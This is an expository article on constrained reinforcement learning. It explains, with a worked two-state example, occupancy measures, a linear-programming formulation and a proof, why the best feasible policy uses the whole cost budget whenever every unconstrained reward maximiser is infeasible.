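# Why optimal policies in constrained reinforcement learning lie on the constraint boundary

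## The constrained decision problem and the claim about its solution

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) models a decision maker who acts repeatedly and wants as much reward as possible while keeping one or more costs within a limit. It extends the Markov decision process, which came out of operations research in the 1950s and is now the usual framework for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns how to act by trial and error. The constrained version suits problems where a single score would hide something important. For example, a robot should reach its target quickly while hitting few obstacles, and a chemical reactor should produce a high yield while staying cool. Later papers generally cite Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* for the model.

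A well-known property of these problems is that if every policy that earns the maximum reward breaks the limit, then the best permitted policy uses up the whole limit. In *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that common learning algorithms, by contrast, often finish training with part of the limit unused.

### The parts of the model

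At each step the process is in some state, and the decision maker picks an action. The action brings a reward and a cost, and the process moves to a next state. The probabilities of moving to each possible next state, called transition probabilities, depend only on the current state and the chosen action. This is known as the Markov property.

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of choosing each available action in each state. A deterministic policy puts all the probability on one action per state, while a randomised policy may spread it over several. In an ordinary finite Markov decision process, some deterministic policy is always among the best, so randomising is unnecessary. *Safe Posterior Sampling for Constrained MDPs with Bounded Constraint Violation* (2023) notes that under a cost limit a deterministic optimal policy may not exist, so the search has to include randomised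 policies. Some engineers dislike randomised policies, and McMahan (2024), in *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, gives the example of a self-driving car that changes lanes at random. But finding the best deterministic policy under a limit on expected cost is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case, whereas linear programming finds the best randomised policy efficiently.

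To compare policies over an unlimited future, the model shrinks later amounts by a discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1. An amount received at step $t$ counts for $\gamma^t$ of its face value. The expected discounted reward and cost of a policy $\pi$ are then

$$J_r(\pi) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[r(s_t,a_t)], \qquad J_c(\pi) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[c(s_t,a_t)],$$

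where $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, and $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the average over everything that could happen under the policy. The factor $(1-\gamma)$ in front is a convention. It makes the weights add up to one, so that a policy earning 1 at every step has a value of 1. Fan and colleagues leave it out, which rescales rewards, costs and the limit alike and changes nothing about which policy is best.

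The cost budget, $d$, is the limit on expected discounted cost. The problem is to maximize $J_r(\pi)$ subject to $J_c(\pi) \le d$. A policy is feasible if it satisfies this constraint and infeasible otherwise. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines feasibility the same way for tasks of fixed length, but with an undiscounted sum of costs. Some versions of the problem have several costs, each with its own limit, as in *CSPO* (2026), a paper on constraint-sensitive training. One cost is enough to state the claim about the boundary.

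A policy's slack is its unused budget, $d - J_c(\pi)$. Its residual is the negative of the slack, $J_c(\pi) - d$, so a policy violates the constraint when its residual is positive. Policies with zero residual form the constraint boundary, and those with negative residual form the feasible interior.

The budget applies to an average. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) illustrates this with a process that should stay below a maximum temperature. Each entry into the hot region incurs a high cost, and the constraint keeps the expected total below a threshold. Single runs may still overheat, since the guarantee holds only on average over many episodes. The boundary claim concerns this expected-cost constraint, but McMahan also treats two stricter kinds. Almost-sure constraints require the total cost of every possible run to fit the budget,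 and anytime constraints require the running total to fit at every moment of every run. These two differ only when costs can be negative, as when a car refuels.

### A two-state example

A two-state problem illustrates all of these quantities with exact numbers. Its states are A and B, and it starts in A.

State A has two actions. "Slow" gives a reward of 1 at a cost of 0 and keeps the process in A. "Fast" gives a reward of 3 at a cost of 1 and moves the process to B. The only action in B is "rest", which gives a reward of 0 at a cost of 0 and returns the process to A. The discount factor is 0.5, all values include the factor $(1-\gamma)$, and the budget is $d = 1/3$.

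Going fast therefore earns three times as much reward as going slow, but it incurs one unit of cost and is followed by a step spent resting. Since B offers no choice, a policy that depends only on the current state is determined by the probability $p$ of choosing "fast" in A.

The cost of such a policy follows from a short calculation. Write $C$ for the expected discounted cost from A before the factor $(1-\gamma)$. With probability $p$ the decision maker goes fast, pays 1, and is back in A two steps later, when everything counts for a quarter. With probability $1-p$ the decision maker goes slow, pays nothing, and is in A again one step later, when everything counts for half. So

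$$C = p\left(1 + \tfrac14 C\right) + (1-p)\,\tfrac12 C, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad C = \frac{4p}{2+p}.$$

Multiplying by 0.5 gives $J_c = 2p/(2+p)$. The same steps for the reward give $J_r = (2+4p)/(2+p)$. Five policies show the range:

| Probability of "fast" in A | Expected reward | Expected cost | Residual | Where the policy lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (always slow) | 1 | 0 | −1/3 | feasible interior |
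| 1/4 | 4/3 | 2/9 | −1/9 | feasible interior |
| 2/5 | 3/2 | 1/3 | 0 | constraint boundary |
| 1/2 | 8/5 | 2/5 | +1/15 | infeasible |
| 1 (always fast) | 2 | 2/3 | +1/3 | infeasible |

Reward and cost both rise with $p$, so the best feasible policy in this family is the one at $p = 2/5$, where the cost equals the budget. Of the two deterministic policies, "always slow" has zero cost but earns less reward, and "always fast" is infeasible because its cost is twice the budget.

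The policy at $p = 2/5$ also shows how weak a limit on average cost can be. A run that opens with "fast" has a discounted cost of at least 1/2 after its first step, which is above the budget of 1/3. A run that opens with "slow" never exceeds 1/3, even if every later visit to A leads to "fast". So 40 per cent of runs exceed the budget, even though the policy is feasible.

### How a program searches for a policy

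The two-state example can be solved with algebra, but there is no such formula for a robot with thousands of possible situations and unknown transition probabilities, and most of the methods at issue search with a policy gradient. The policy is a function with adjustable parameters, typically the weights of a neural network. The gradient of the expected reward lists, for each parameter, the rate at which the expected reward would change if that parameter moved slightly. The program runs the current policy, records the actions taken and the rewards that followed, estimates the gradient from those records, moves the parameters a small distance along it, and repeats. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes the effect of each update as raising the probability of actions that led to high returns and lowering the probability of actions that led to low returns. *Reinforcement Learning from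 Human Feedback* (2025) separates the estimate into a direction in parameter space that makes a given action more likely and a weight whose sign determines whether the update goes along that direction or against it.

Applying the same procedure to costs gives a cost gradient, and constrained problems are difficult because of how this gradient relates to the reward gradient. In the two-state example, with $p$ itself as the parameter, the reward changes at the rate $6/(2+p)^2$ and the cost at the rate $4/(2+p)^2$. Both rates are positive for every $p$, so following the reward gradient alone pushes $p$ towards 1 and crosses the budget at 2/5 on the way. Fan and colleagues use the term gradient conflict for cases where a step that improves reward near an active constraint also raises cost. Constrained methods differ in how they handle this conflict.

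### The claim and its two halves

Fan and colleagues state in their abstract that the optimal policy lies exactly on the constraint boundary whenever the constraint is active at the optimum. They add that standard gradient-based methods do not exploit this and "often settle in the feasible interior".

The claim that optimal policies lie on the constraint boundary but gradient methods stop short of it combines a mathematical statement with an observation about algorithms, and each needs its own support. A proof of where the optimal policy lies would not show what path an algorithm takes or where it stops. Even if a method always stopped inside the boundary, that would not be evidence against the mathematical statement.

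The mathematical half of the claim, as the abstract words it, is true by definition. The textbook chapter *Theory of Constrained Optimization* defines an inequality constraint as active at a feasible point if it holds with equality there, and inactive if the inequality is strict. For a CMDP, "the constraint is active at this policy" and "this policy lies on the constraint boundary" both mean $J_c(\pi) = d$. The claim therefore adds no information about a particular problem, because applying it requires already knowing the cost of the optimal policy.

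The claim depends on the condition that makes the constraint active. The same chapter gives a simple illustration outside reinforcement learning, which is to minimise $x_1 + x_2$ over a disc of radius $\sqrt2$ centred on the origin. From any point strictly inside the disc, a short enough step in any direction stays inside, and some direction always lowers the sum, so no interior point can be the solution. The solution is $(-1,-1)$, on the boundary. If the objective is instead $x_1^2 + x_2^2$, the minimum over the same disc is at the centre, and the constraint does not affect the solution. An inequality constraint therefore does not by itself put the solution on the boundary. The solution lies there when the unconstrained problem has no minimum inside the permitted region that is as good.

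The theorem in the body of Fan and colleagues' paper gives such a condition for CMDPs. Suppose that there are finitely many states and actions, that at least one policy is feasible, and that no policy which maximises reward without regard to cost is feasible. Then every optimal policy of the constrained problem has an expected cost of exactly $d$. The theorem adds two things to the abstract's sentence. First, one can check its condition without knowing the constrained solution, by solving the easier unconstrained problem and computing the expected cost of its solutions. Second, its conclusion covers every optimal policy, whereas the definition of "active" concerns one policy at a time. If several policies tie for the highest reward, the condition fails if even one of them is feasible.

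In the two-state example, "always fast" is the only policy with the maximum reward of 2, and its cost is 2/3. With a budget of 1/3, this policy is infeasible, so the condition holds. With a budget of 1, it would be feasible with slack of 1/3, so the constraint would be inactive and the best policy would lie in the interior.

The disc picture is only a guide to why the theorem is true. Expected reward is generally not a concave function of a policy's parameters, so it can have local peaks and flat areas inside the feasible region where a small step does not increase the reward. The proof avoids this by describing a policy by how often it visits each state and takes each action there, which makes the whole problem a linear program.

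The observation about software has weaker support. "Settle in the interior" describes one kind of failure, and Fan and colleagues mention another in their discussion of related work. Many methods weight the cost by a multiplier and adjust it during training according to measured violations. Fan and colleagues describe the resulting dynamics as sensitive and liable to oscillate, which suggests a policy that swings back and forth across the budget more than one that settles below it. They also acknowledge that methods which combine the reward and cost gradients can reach an active boundary, but object that the updates contain no separate term that steers the policy there.

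The evidence that existing methods often settle inside the feasible region comes from a small experiment. Fan and colleagues trained policies on one simulated navigation task, SafetyPointGoal1-v0, and compared their boundary-seeking method with CRPO and ESPO. CRPO switches between improving reward and reducing cost depending on whether the constraint currently holds, while ESPO balances the two gradients in one update. Both stayed well inside the feasible region, while the boundary-seeking method kept its cost near the limit and earned the highest reward. The comparison included no multiplier method, although the paper discusses that family first, and the paper cautions that the results don't imply a general ranking across environments. The experiment shows that methods can settle inside the feasible region, but not how often they do.

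Unused budget does not always mean lost reward. According to Fan and colleagues, a policy in the interior can gain reward by a small step towards higher cost only where the reward and cost gradients point in broadly the same direction. The two gradients always do in the two-state example, and an algorithm that stopped at $p = 1/4$ would leave a third of its budget unused and earn 4/3 instead of the possible 3/2.

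## Occupancy measures and the linear program

A policy's expected reward is an average over endlessly many possible futures, but to compute it one only needs to know how often the policy takes each action in each state. The occupancy measure records these frequencies. It gives each pair of a state $s$ and an action $a$ the weight

$$x^\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\Pr\nolimits_\pi(s_t=s,\;a_t=a),$$

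where the probability is that of being in state $s$ at step $t$ and choosing $a$ there. Ko, Tewari and Hong (2025), in *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage*, use this definition, and other authors call the same object an occupation measure or a set of state-action frequencies.

The weights add up to one over all pairs, so the occupancy measure is a probability distribution. Suppose that the process stops with probability $1-\gamma$ after every step. Then $x^\pi(s,a)$ is the probability that $(s,a)$ is the last pair before the process stops. Piunovskiy and Zhang (2024), in *Extreme occupation measures in Markov decision processes with an absorbing state*, mention this interpretation of discounting as a random "killing time".

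In the two-state example the discount factor is 0.5, so discounting is equivalent to stopping with probability 1/2 after each step. The "always slow" policy puts all its weight on "slow". The "always fast" policy alternates between A and B, going fast at steps 0, 2, 4 and so on. Those steps have weights 1/2, 1/8, 1/32, ..., which add up to 2/3 for "fast" and leave 1/3 for "rest".

The expected reward at step $t$ is the sum, over all pairs, of the reward for the pair times its probability at that step. Weighting each step by $(1-\gamma)\gamma^t$ and adding over all steps gives

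$$J_r(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\,x^\pi(s,a), \qquad J_c(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} c(s,a)\,x^\pi(s,a).$$

For "always fast" these sums are $3\cdot\tfrac23 = 2$ and $1\cdot\tfrac23 = \tfrac23$, the same values as before.

### The flow equations

A decision maker cannot pick the frequencies freely. Going fast in A leads to B, so a policy that often goes fast must also spend time resting. The flow equations express these restrictions for every state.

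Let $\rho(s')$ be the probability that the process starts in $s'$, and let $P(s'\mid s,a)$ be the probability of moving to $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$. To be in $s'$ at step $t+1$, the process must have come from some pair $(s,a)$ at step $t$, so

$$\Pr\nolimits_\pi(s_{t+1}=s') = \sum_{s,a} P(s'\mid s,a)\,\Pr\nolimits_\pi(s_t=s,\;a_t=a).$$

Multiply both sides by $(1-\gamma)\gamma^{t+1}$, add over all $t$ from zero upwards, and then add the missing term for step 0, which is $(1-\gamma)\rho(s')$. The result is

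$$\sum_{a} x(s',a) = (1-\gamma)\,\rho(s') + \gamma\sum_{s,a} P(s'\mid s,a)\,x(s,a) \qquad\text{for every state } s'.$$

The left side is the total weight on $s'$ across all actions. The right side is the weight that starts in $s'$ plus the discounted weight that flows in from other pairs. Summing the equations over all states shows that the total weight equals $(1-\gamma)$ plus $\gamma$ times itself, so it must be 1 and needs no separate equation.

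Without the factor $(1-\gamma)$, the weights would add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$. The online chapter *Linear programming formulation* includes the factor in its definition of the occupancy measure but omits it from its flow equations, so a reader who checks numbers against it has to rescale either the measure or the equations.

For the two-state example, the equations for A and B are

$$x_{\text{slow}} + x_{\text{fast}} = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,(x_{\text{slow}} + x_{\text{rest}}), \qquad x_{\text{rest}} = \tfrac12\,x_{\text{fast}}.$$

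The first equation holds because the process starts in A and both "slow" and "rest" lead there. The second holds because only "fast" leads to B. Substituting the second equation into the first gives $x_{\text{slow}} = 1 - 1.5\,x_{\text{fast}}$, so $x_{\text{fast}}$ determines the whole occupancy measure. Since no weight can be negative, $x_{\text{fast}}$ lies between 0 and 2/3.

### From frequencies back to a policy

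The derivation shows that every policy's occupancy measure satisfies the flow equations. We can replace policies with these equations only if every non-negative solution is also the occupancy measure of some policy.

Take any such solution $x$ and write $X(s)=\sum_a x(s,a)$ for the total weight on state $s$. Wherever this total is positive, define

$$\pi(a\mid s) = \frac{x(s,a)}{\sum_{a'}x(s,a')}.$$

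This is the share of the weight on $s$ that belongs to action $a$. It remains to check that $\pi$ really produces $x$. Substituting $x(s,a)=X(s)\,\pi(a\mid s)$ into the flow equations leaves

$$X(s') = (1-\gamma)\,\rho(s') + \gamma\sum_s P_\pi(s'\mid s)\,X(s),$$

where $P_\pi(s'\mid s)$ is the probability of moving from $s$ to $s'$ under $\pi$. The state frequencies that $\pi$ actually produces satisfy these equations too. If they differed from $X$, the difference $D$ would satisfy $D(s')=\gamma\sum_s P_\pi(s'\mid s)D(s)$. Taking absolute values and adding over all states gives $\sum|D|\le\gamma\sum|D|$, and since $\gamma$ is below 1, $D$ must be zero everywhere. So $\pi$ visits each state exactly as often as $x$ requires, and its action shares match by construction.

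The formula for $\pi$ is undefined in states with zero total weight. That weight is a sum of non-negative terms, so it is zero only if every term is zero. The process therefore has no chance of being in such a state at any step, and the action probabilities there have no effect on $x$. Ko and colleagues give every action the same probability in these states. Guo and Laurière (2026), in *Optimization Frameworks & Learning Algorithms for Discrete-Time Mean Field Games*, allow any probabilities, so one occupancy measure can correspond to many policies. For example, "always slow" never reaches B. If B had a second action, all policies that go slow in A would share one occupancy measure, whatever they did in B.

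The two directions together also imply that the policy with $p=2/5$, the best of those that look only at the current state, is the best of all feasible policies, including those that remember past actions. The derivation of the flow equations does not depend on how the decision maker picks actions, so the equations also hold for policies with memory. Applying the recovery formula to the occupancy measure of a policy with memory gives a memoryless policy with the same frequencies, and hence the same expected reward and cost.

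It is best only when the process starts in A. From B, the first step is a forced rest, so every later reward and cost counts half as much. "Always fast" then costs exactly 1/3, fits the budget, and becomes the best feasible policy. Without a budget, it would be the best policy from either state. An ordinary Markov decision process always has a policy that is optimal from every starting state, but a constrained one generally does not, which is why the starting distribution $\rho$ is part of the problem.

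### The program and its solution

Since the flow equations describe exactly the frequencies that policies can produce, one can search over frequencies instead of policies:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{maximise}\quad & \sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\,x(s,a)\\
\text{subject to}\quad & \sum_a x(s',a) - \gamma\sum_{s,a}P(s'\mid s,a)\,x(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,\rho(s') \quad\text{for every } s',\\
& \sum_{s,a} c(s,a)\,x(s,a) \le d,\\
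& x(s,a)\ge 0 \quad\text{for every } s,a.
\end{aligned}$$

This is a linear program because the objective and all the constraints use weighted sums of the unknowns, with fixed weights. It has one unknown per state-action pair, one flow equation per state, and one cost constraint. A problem with several costs has one constraint for each.

The flow equations and the sign conditions define the occupancy polytope, which is bounded because the weights add up to one. The cost row removes the part that exceeds the budget. *Embedding Safety into RL* (Milosevic, Müller and Scherf, 2025) calls what remains the safe occupancy set. Applying the recovery formula to the program's solution gives an optimal policy. *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach* (Bai, Bedi and colleagues, 2021) cites a theorem in Altman's 1999 book for this result.

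Ko and colleagues instead write the cost row as a lower limit on a second reward. Because the weights sum to one, keeping the expected cost at or below $d$ is the same as keeping the expected value of $1-c$ at or above $1-d$.

In the two-state example, replacing $x_{\text{slow}}$ by $1-1.5\,x_{\text{fast}}$ reduces the program to one unknown:

$$\text{maximise}\quad 1 + 1.5\,x_{\text{fast}} \quad\text{subject to}\quad x_{\text{fast}}\le d,\quad 0\le x_{\text{fast}}\le\tfrac23.$$

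The reward is $x_{\text{slow}}+3\,x_{\text{fast}}$, which simplifies to $1+1.5\,x_{\text{fast}}$, and the cost is $x_{\text{fast}}$. With $d=1/3$, the best choice is $x_{\text{fast}}=1/3$, which leaves weight 1/2 on "slow" and 1/6 on "rest" and earns a reward of 1.5. State A has total weight 5/6, so the recovered policy goes fast with probability $\tfrac13\div\tfrac56=0.4$, which matches the earlier result.

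Without the flow equations, the weights would only have to add up to one, and the best choice within the budget would be 2/3 on "slow" and 1/3 on "fast", with a reward of 5/3. No policy can earn that reward, because going fast without ever resting is impossible.

In practice a solver may return a slightly suboptimal solution. Guo and Laurière prove, for problems of fixed length without a cost limit, that any solution of the program within $\epsilon$ of the best value gives a policy within $\epsilon$ of the best reward, and vice versa. This follows because the program's objective equals the policy's expected reward. The argument applies to solutions that satisfy the flow equations. Weights that violate them still define a policy, but the policy's occupancy measure differs from those weights. For example, weights of 1/2 on "slow" and 1/2 on "fast" yield a policy that goes fast with probability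 0.5. Its true weights are 2/5 on "slow", 2/5 on "fast" and 1/5 on resting, which the original weights left out.

### Why the same quantities are not linear in the policy

Each additional 0.1 of occupancy weight on "fast" adds 0.1 to the cost and 0.15 to the reward, regardless of the starting weight. As a function of the action probability $p$, however, the cost is $2p/(2+p)$, so equal increases in $p$ have unequal effects. Raising $p$ from 0 to 0.1 adds about 0.095 to the cost, while raising it from 0.9 to 1 adds only about 0.046. A policy that already goes fast most of the time is in B more often, so raising $p$ affects fewer of its steps.

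The same happens in general. The probability of reaching a state at step $t$ is a sum over all the paths that lead there, and each path contributes a product of the action probabilities along it. Changing the policy in one state changes a factor at every visit to that state, and also changes how often the process visits every other state. Solving the flow equations for the state frequencies of a fixed policy gives, in matrix form,

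$$X = (1-\gamma)\,(I-\gamma P_\pi^{\top})^{-1}\rho,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $P_\pi$ is the matrix of the policy's transition probabilities. The policy sits inside a matrix inverse, so the frequencies are generally ratios of polynomials in the action probabilities. The denominator $2+p$ in the example comes from this inverse.

A neural network usually outputs unrestricted numbers, which a further formula converts into probabilities. With a single parameter $\theta$ and the standard conversion $p=1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, the cost in the example becomes $2/(3+2e^{-\theta})$, an S-shaped curve that is almost flat at both ends. The policy uses exactly the whole budget at $\theta=-\ln 1.5$, or about $-0.41$. The underlying problem is the same, since each $\theta$ still corresponds to one point of the occupancy polytope, but a step of fixed size in $\theta$ can move that point a long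 way or hardly at all. *Convergence and Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) accordingly treats the search over policies as a problem with a nonconcave objective and a nonconvex feasible set.

### Mixing two policies

The two-state example has two deterministic policies. Mixing them half and half is a natural way to meet the budget, but the two ways to do this give different results.

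| Mixture of "always slow" and "always fast" | Weight on slow | Weight on fast | Weight on rest | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the occupancy measures | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 3/2 | 1/3 |
| Average of the action probabilities | 2/5 | 2/5 | 1/5 | 8/5 | 2/5 |

Averaging the occupancy measures gives exactly the optimum. Averaging the action probabilities gives $p=0.5$, which exceeds the budget by a fifth.

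The first kind of mixture corresponds to tossing one coin before the start and then following the chosen policy for ever. Its cost is the average of 0 and 2/3, since half of all runs follow each policy. The second corresponds to tossing a new coin at every visit to A. To turn the first mixture into action probabilities, one has to weight each policy by the time it spends in the state concerned. If a mixture gives weight $\alpha$ to policy $\pi_1$ and $1-\alpha$ to $\pi_2$, whose state frequencies are $X_1$ and $X_2$, the recovery formula gives

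$$\pi(a\mid s) = \frac{\alpha X_1(s)\,\pi_1(a\mid s) + (1-\alpha)X_2(s)\,\pi_2(a\mid s)}{\alpha X_1(s) + (1-\alpha)X_2(s)}.$$

"Always slow" spends all its time in A and "always fast" spends only two thirds of its time there, so "always slow" gets more weight and the probability of "fast" in A is 0.4. It would equal the plain average of 0.5 only if both policies spent the same amount of time in A.

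Any weighted average of two occupancy measures also satisfies the flow equations, so it is the occupancy measure of some policy. That policy's reward and cost are the same weighted averages of the two original rewards and costs. Arguments about constrained problems use this property repeatedly. Denardo, Feinberg and Rothblum's *On Occupation Measures for Total-Reward MDPs* studies the reverse operation, which splits the occupancy measure of a randomised policy into a weighted average of those of simpler policies. In the example, the occupancy measure of the policy with $p=0.4$ is the equally weighted average of those of the two deterministic policies. The number of deterministic policies such a split requires depends on the corners of the polytope.

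Policies with equal occupancy measures can exceed the budget in different shares of runs. For example, a policy that tosses a single coin at the start has the same expected reward and cost as one that goes fast with probability 0.4 at each visit. The first exceeds the budget in 50 per cent of runs, since every run of "always fast" costs 2/3, while the second does so in 40 per cent. The occupancy measure keeps only the information needed for expected sums, so the linear program cannot limit the share of runs that exceed the budget without a larger description of the state.

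### Where the formulation comes from

The linear program predates work on constraints in reinforcement learning. In *Linear Programming and Sequential Decisions*, Manne (1960) used an inventory control example in which a firm repeatedly decides how much stock to order. His unknowns were the joint probabilities of a stock level and an order, which serve as the occupancy measure when the goal is a long-run average cost without discounting. Manne thought the method might be an efficient alternative to dynamic programming, which works with the value of each state. He also found the close link between linear and dynamic programming interesting, regardless of its computational use.

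d'Epenoux (1963), in *A Probabilistic Production and Inventory Problem*, combined dynamic and linear programming for discounted costs. Piunovskiy and Zhang credit an earlier French paper of his, from 1960, as perhaps the first to turn a discounted problem into a linear program. Derman (1962) considered several control problems with finitely many states and decisions, showed that the optimal rules belong to a smaller class of rules, and used linear programs to find them within it. His book of 1970 then gave a chapter to state-action frequencies and problems with constraints.

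By the early 1980s, handling constraints had become one of the main reasons for using linear programming to solve Markov decision problems. Kallenberg's *Linear Programming and Finite Markovian Control Problems* (1983) lists three advantages of the method: industrial firms already had the software, the solution shows how the optimal policy responds to changes in the data, and one can add constraints. Kallenberg knew of no other technique for constrained problems. Altman's 1999 book sets out the theory for discounted and average costs, and covers both multiplier methods and the linear program.

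### Large and continuous problems

Linear programming gives an exact solution when the numbers of states and actions are moderate and the transition probabilities are known. Most applications of reinforcement learning don't meet one or both of these conditions.

The number of states grows very quickly as the description becomes more detailed. A robot whose condition is described by ten measurements, each rounded to one of 100 values, has $100^{10} = 10^{20}$ states, and the program needs a flow equation for each. With infinitely many states, the program is difficult to solve in principle, not just in practice. *Denumerable Constrained Markov Decision Processes and Finite Approximations* derives a program with infinitely many unknowns for problems whose states can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and turns to finite approximations because one cannot expect to solve it. For more general state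 spaces, including continuous ones, *Constrained Markov control processes with randomized discounted cost criteria* (2014) proves that the constrained problem is equivalent to an infinite-dimensional linear program.

These results preserve the theory but do not provide a practical method. Saldi (2018), in *Finite-State Approximations to Discounted and Average Cost Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, proves that the optimal value of a finite-state approximation converges to that of the original problem. Convergence alone does not establish how many states a given accuracy requires, and dividing each of ten measurements more finely soon produces state counts like $10^{20}$ again. For this reason, Milosevic and colleagues judge linear programming methods unsuitable for high-dimensional or continuous control.

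The transition probabilities are the other obstacle, since they appear as coefficients in every flow equation. Bai and colleagues point out that a learning algorithm in a realistic environment does not have them. The algorithm can estimate them from experience and solve the linear program with the estimates, which works when the estimates are accurate.

Ko and colleagues take a different approach for cases where only a fixed set of recorded data is available. They express the occupancy measure as a ratio to the frequencies in the data, so that averages over the records can replace the unknown probabilities. The formula for recovering a policy from these ratios requires the true frequencies behind the data, which are unknown, so a common substitute is to imitate the recorded actions, weighted by the estimated ratios. Ko and colleagues construct a case with two states and two actions in which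 the ratios would yield an optimal policy if the true frequencies were known, but the substitute returns a suboptimal one with a probability that does not shrink as the data grow. Their algorithm therefore keeps the policy as a separate unknown in a rewritten version of the program.

Ding and colleagues give three reasons for searching over policies directly instead. The search can monitor the expected reward and cost, a neural network can cover a very large number of states with far fewer parameters, and simulated runs of the policy are enough to estimate a gradient. However, the search loses the linear structure and can find only policies that the network can represent. If the network cannot represent the policy recovered from the linear program's solution, even a perfect search may end at a lower reward.

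## Why the best feasible policy spends the whole budget

Reward and cost are linear in the occupancy measure, and any weighted average of two achievable occupancy measures is also achievable. The boundary theorem of Fan and colleagues follows from little more than these two facts. It applies to finite discounted problems and covers all stationary policies, whose action probabilities depend only on the current state. It states that if some policy is feasible, but every policy that maximises reward when cost is ignored is infeasible, then every optimal policy of the constrained problem has a cost of exactly $d$.

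### The proof

An occupancy measure $x$ has reward $R(x)$ and cost $C(x)$. The constrained problem has a solution because the reward is continuous and the feasible part of the polytope is closed and bounded. *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2023) gives this argument for tasks of fixed length.

Suppose, for contradiction, that some optimal policy leaves part of the budget unused. Let $x^*$ be its occupancy measure, so that $C(x^*) < d$. Let $x^r$ be the occupancy measure of an unconstrained maximiser. By assumption, $C(x^r) > d$.

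The unconstrained maximiser has a strictly higher expected return than the supposed optimum. Its return is at least as high because it is the maximum over all policies. If the two returns were equal, the supposed optimum would be a feasible unconstrained maximiser, which the assumption rules out.

Now draw a straight line from one to the other:

$$x_\lambda = (1-\lambda)\,x^* + \lambda\,x^r, \qquad 0\le\lambda\le1.$$

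Each point on the line is the occupancy measure of some policy, since the polytope is convex. Its reward and cost are

$$R(x_\lambda) = R(x^*) + \lambda\,[R(x^r)-R(x^*)], \qquad C(x_\lambda) = C(x^*) + \lambda\,[C(x^r)-C(x^*)].$$

The reward rises as soon as $\lambda$ leaves zero. The cost rises as well, but it starts below $d$ and stays within the budget as long as

$$\lambda \le \frac{d-C(x^*)}{C(x^r)-C(x^*)}.$$

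The numerator is the slack of the supposed optimum, which is positive. The denominator is larger than the numerator because $C(x^r)$ exceeds $d$. The fraction therefore lies strictly between 0 and 1, and any positive $\lambda$ up to that value gives a feasible policy with a higher reward than $x^*$. This contradicts the claim that $x^*$ is optimal. (Fan and colleagues print the proof twice. The version in their main text has a cost in one formula where a reward belongs, and the appendix has it right.)

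Suppose someone claims that the policy with $p=1/4$ is the best feasible policy in the two-state example. With a budget of 1/3, the longest allowed step from this policy towards "always fast" is $(1/3-2/9)\div(2/3-2/9)=1/4$.

| Step $\lambda$ towards "always fast" | Reward | Cost | Probability of "fast" in A | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4/3 | 2/9 | 1/4 | yes |
| 1/8 | 17/12 | 5/18 | 10/31 | yes |
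| 1/4 | 3/2 | 1/3 | 2/5 | yes, with no slack |
| 1/2 | 5/3 | 4/9 | 4/7 | no |
| 1 | 2 | 2/3 | 1 | no |

In this example, the longest step ends at the best feasible policy because the polytope is a line segment. In a larger problem, the same step gives a better policy, but not necessarily the best one.

The step length also yields a lower bound on what unused budget costs. A feasible policy with occupancy measure $x$ earns less than the constrained optimum by at least

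$$\frac{d-C(x)}{C(x^r)-C(x)}\,[R(x^r)-R(x)].$$

For $p=1/4$ this is $\tfrac14\cdot\tfrac23=\tfrac16$, which is exactly the difference between 4/3 and 3/2.

$x^r$ only has to earn more than $x^*$ for the argument to hold; it doesn't have to be the best of all policies. So if any infeasible policy earns a higher reward than a feasible policy with slack, that feasible policy is not optimal.

By the same reasoning, an optimal policy with slack would still be optimal if the constraint were removed. Omidi, Begum and colleagues (2026), in *Computing Optimal Non-stationary Policies for the Probabilistic Reach–Avoid Problems*, use this fact for controllers that must reach a goal while avoiding dangerous states. When the safety limit is inactive at the solution, they construct the policy as if there were no limit.

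The theorem does not imply that every policy on the constraint boundary is good. Suppose state A had a third action, "spin", that costs 1, earns nothing and keeps the process in A. A policy that spins with probability 1/3 and otherwise goes slow spends exactly the whole budget but earns 2/3, while "always slow" spends none of it and earns 1.

### The constraint boundary and the faces of the polytope

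The word "boundary" can refer to the constraint boundary or to the boundary of the occupancy polytope, which consists of flat faces and does not depend on the budget. If we exclude state-action pairs that no policy can reach, a point lies on one of these faces when at least one pair has zero weight.

The corners of the polytope have many zero weights. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that in problems with long-run average costs, $n$ states and $m$ actions per state, at least $n(m-1)$ of the $nm$ weights are zero at every corner. The same count holds for discounted problems, which also have $n$ independent equations. Each corner therefore has at most $n$ positive weights, or one per state if the policy visits every state. *The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs* (2021) cites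 the underlying classical result that the corners are the occupancy measures of deterministic policies. The two-state example has three weights and two flow equations, so at least one weight is zero at each corner. Its two corners are "always slow" and "always fast".

A linear reward reaches its maximum over a polytope at a corner. An unconstrained maximiser can therefore always be found on the faces, however generous the budget. The constrained optimum may be nowhere near them:

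| Policy and budget | On a face of the polytope | On the constraint boundary |
|---|---|---|
| "Always slow", $d=1/3$ | yes | no |
| $p=1/4$, $d=1/3$ | no | no |
| $p=2/5$, $d=1/3$ (optimal) | no | yes |
| "Always fast", $d=2/3$ (optimal) | yes | yes |
| "Always fast", $d=1$ (optimal) | yes | no |

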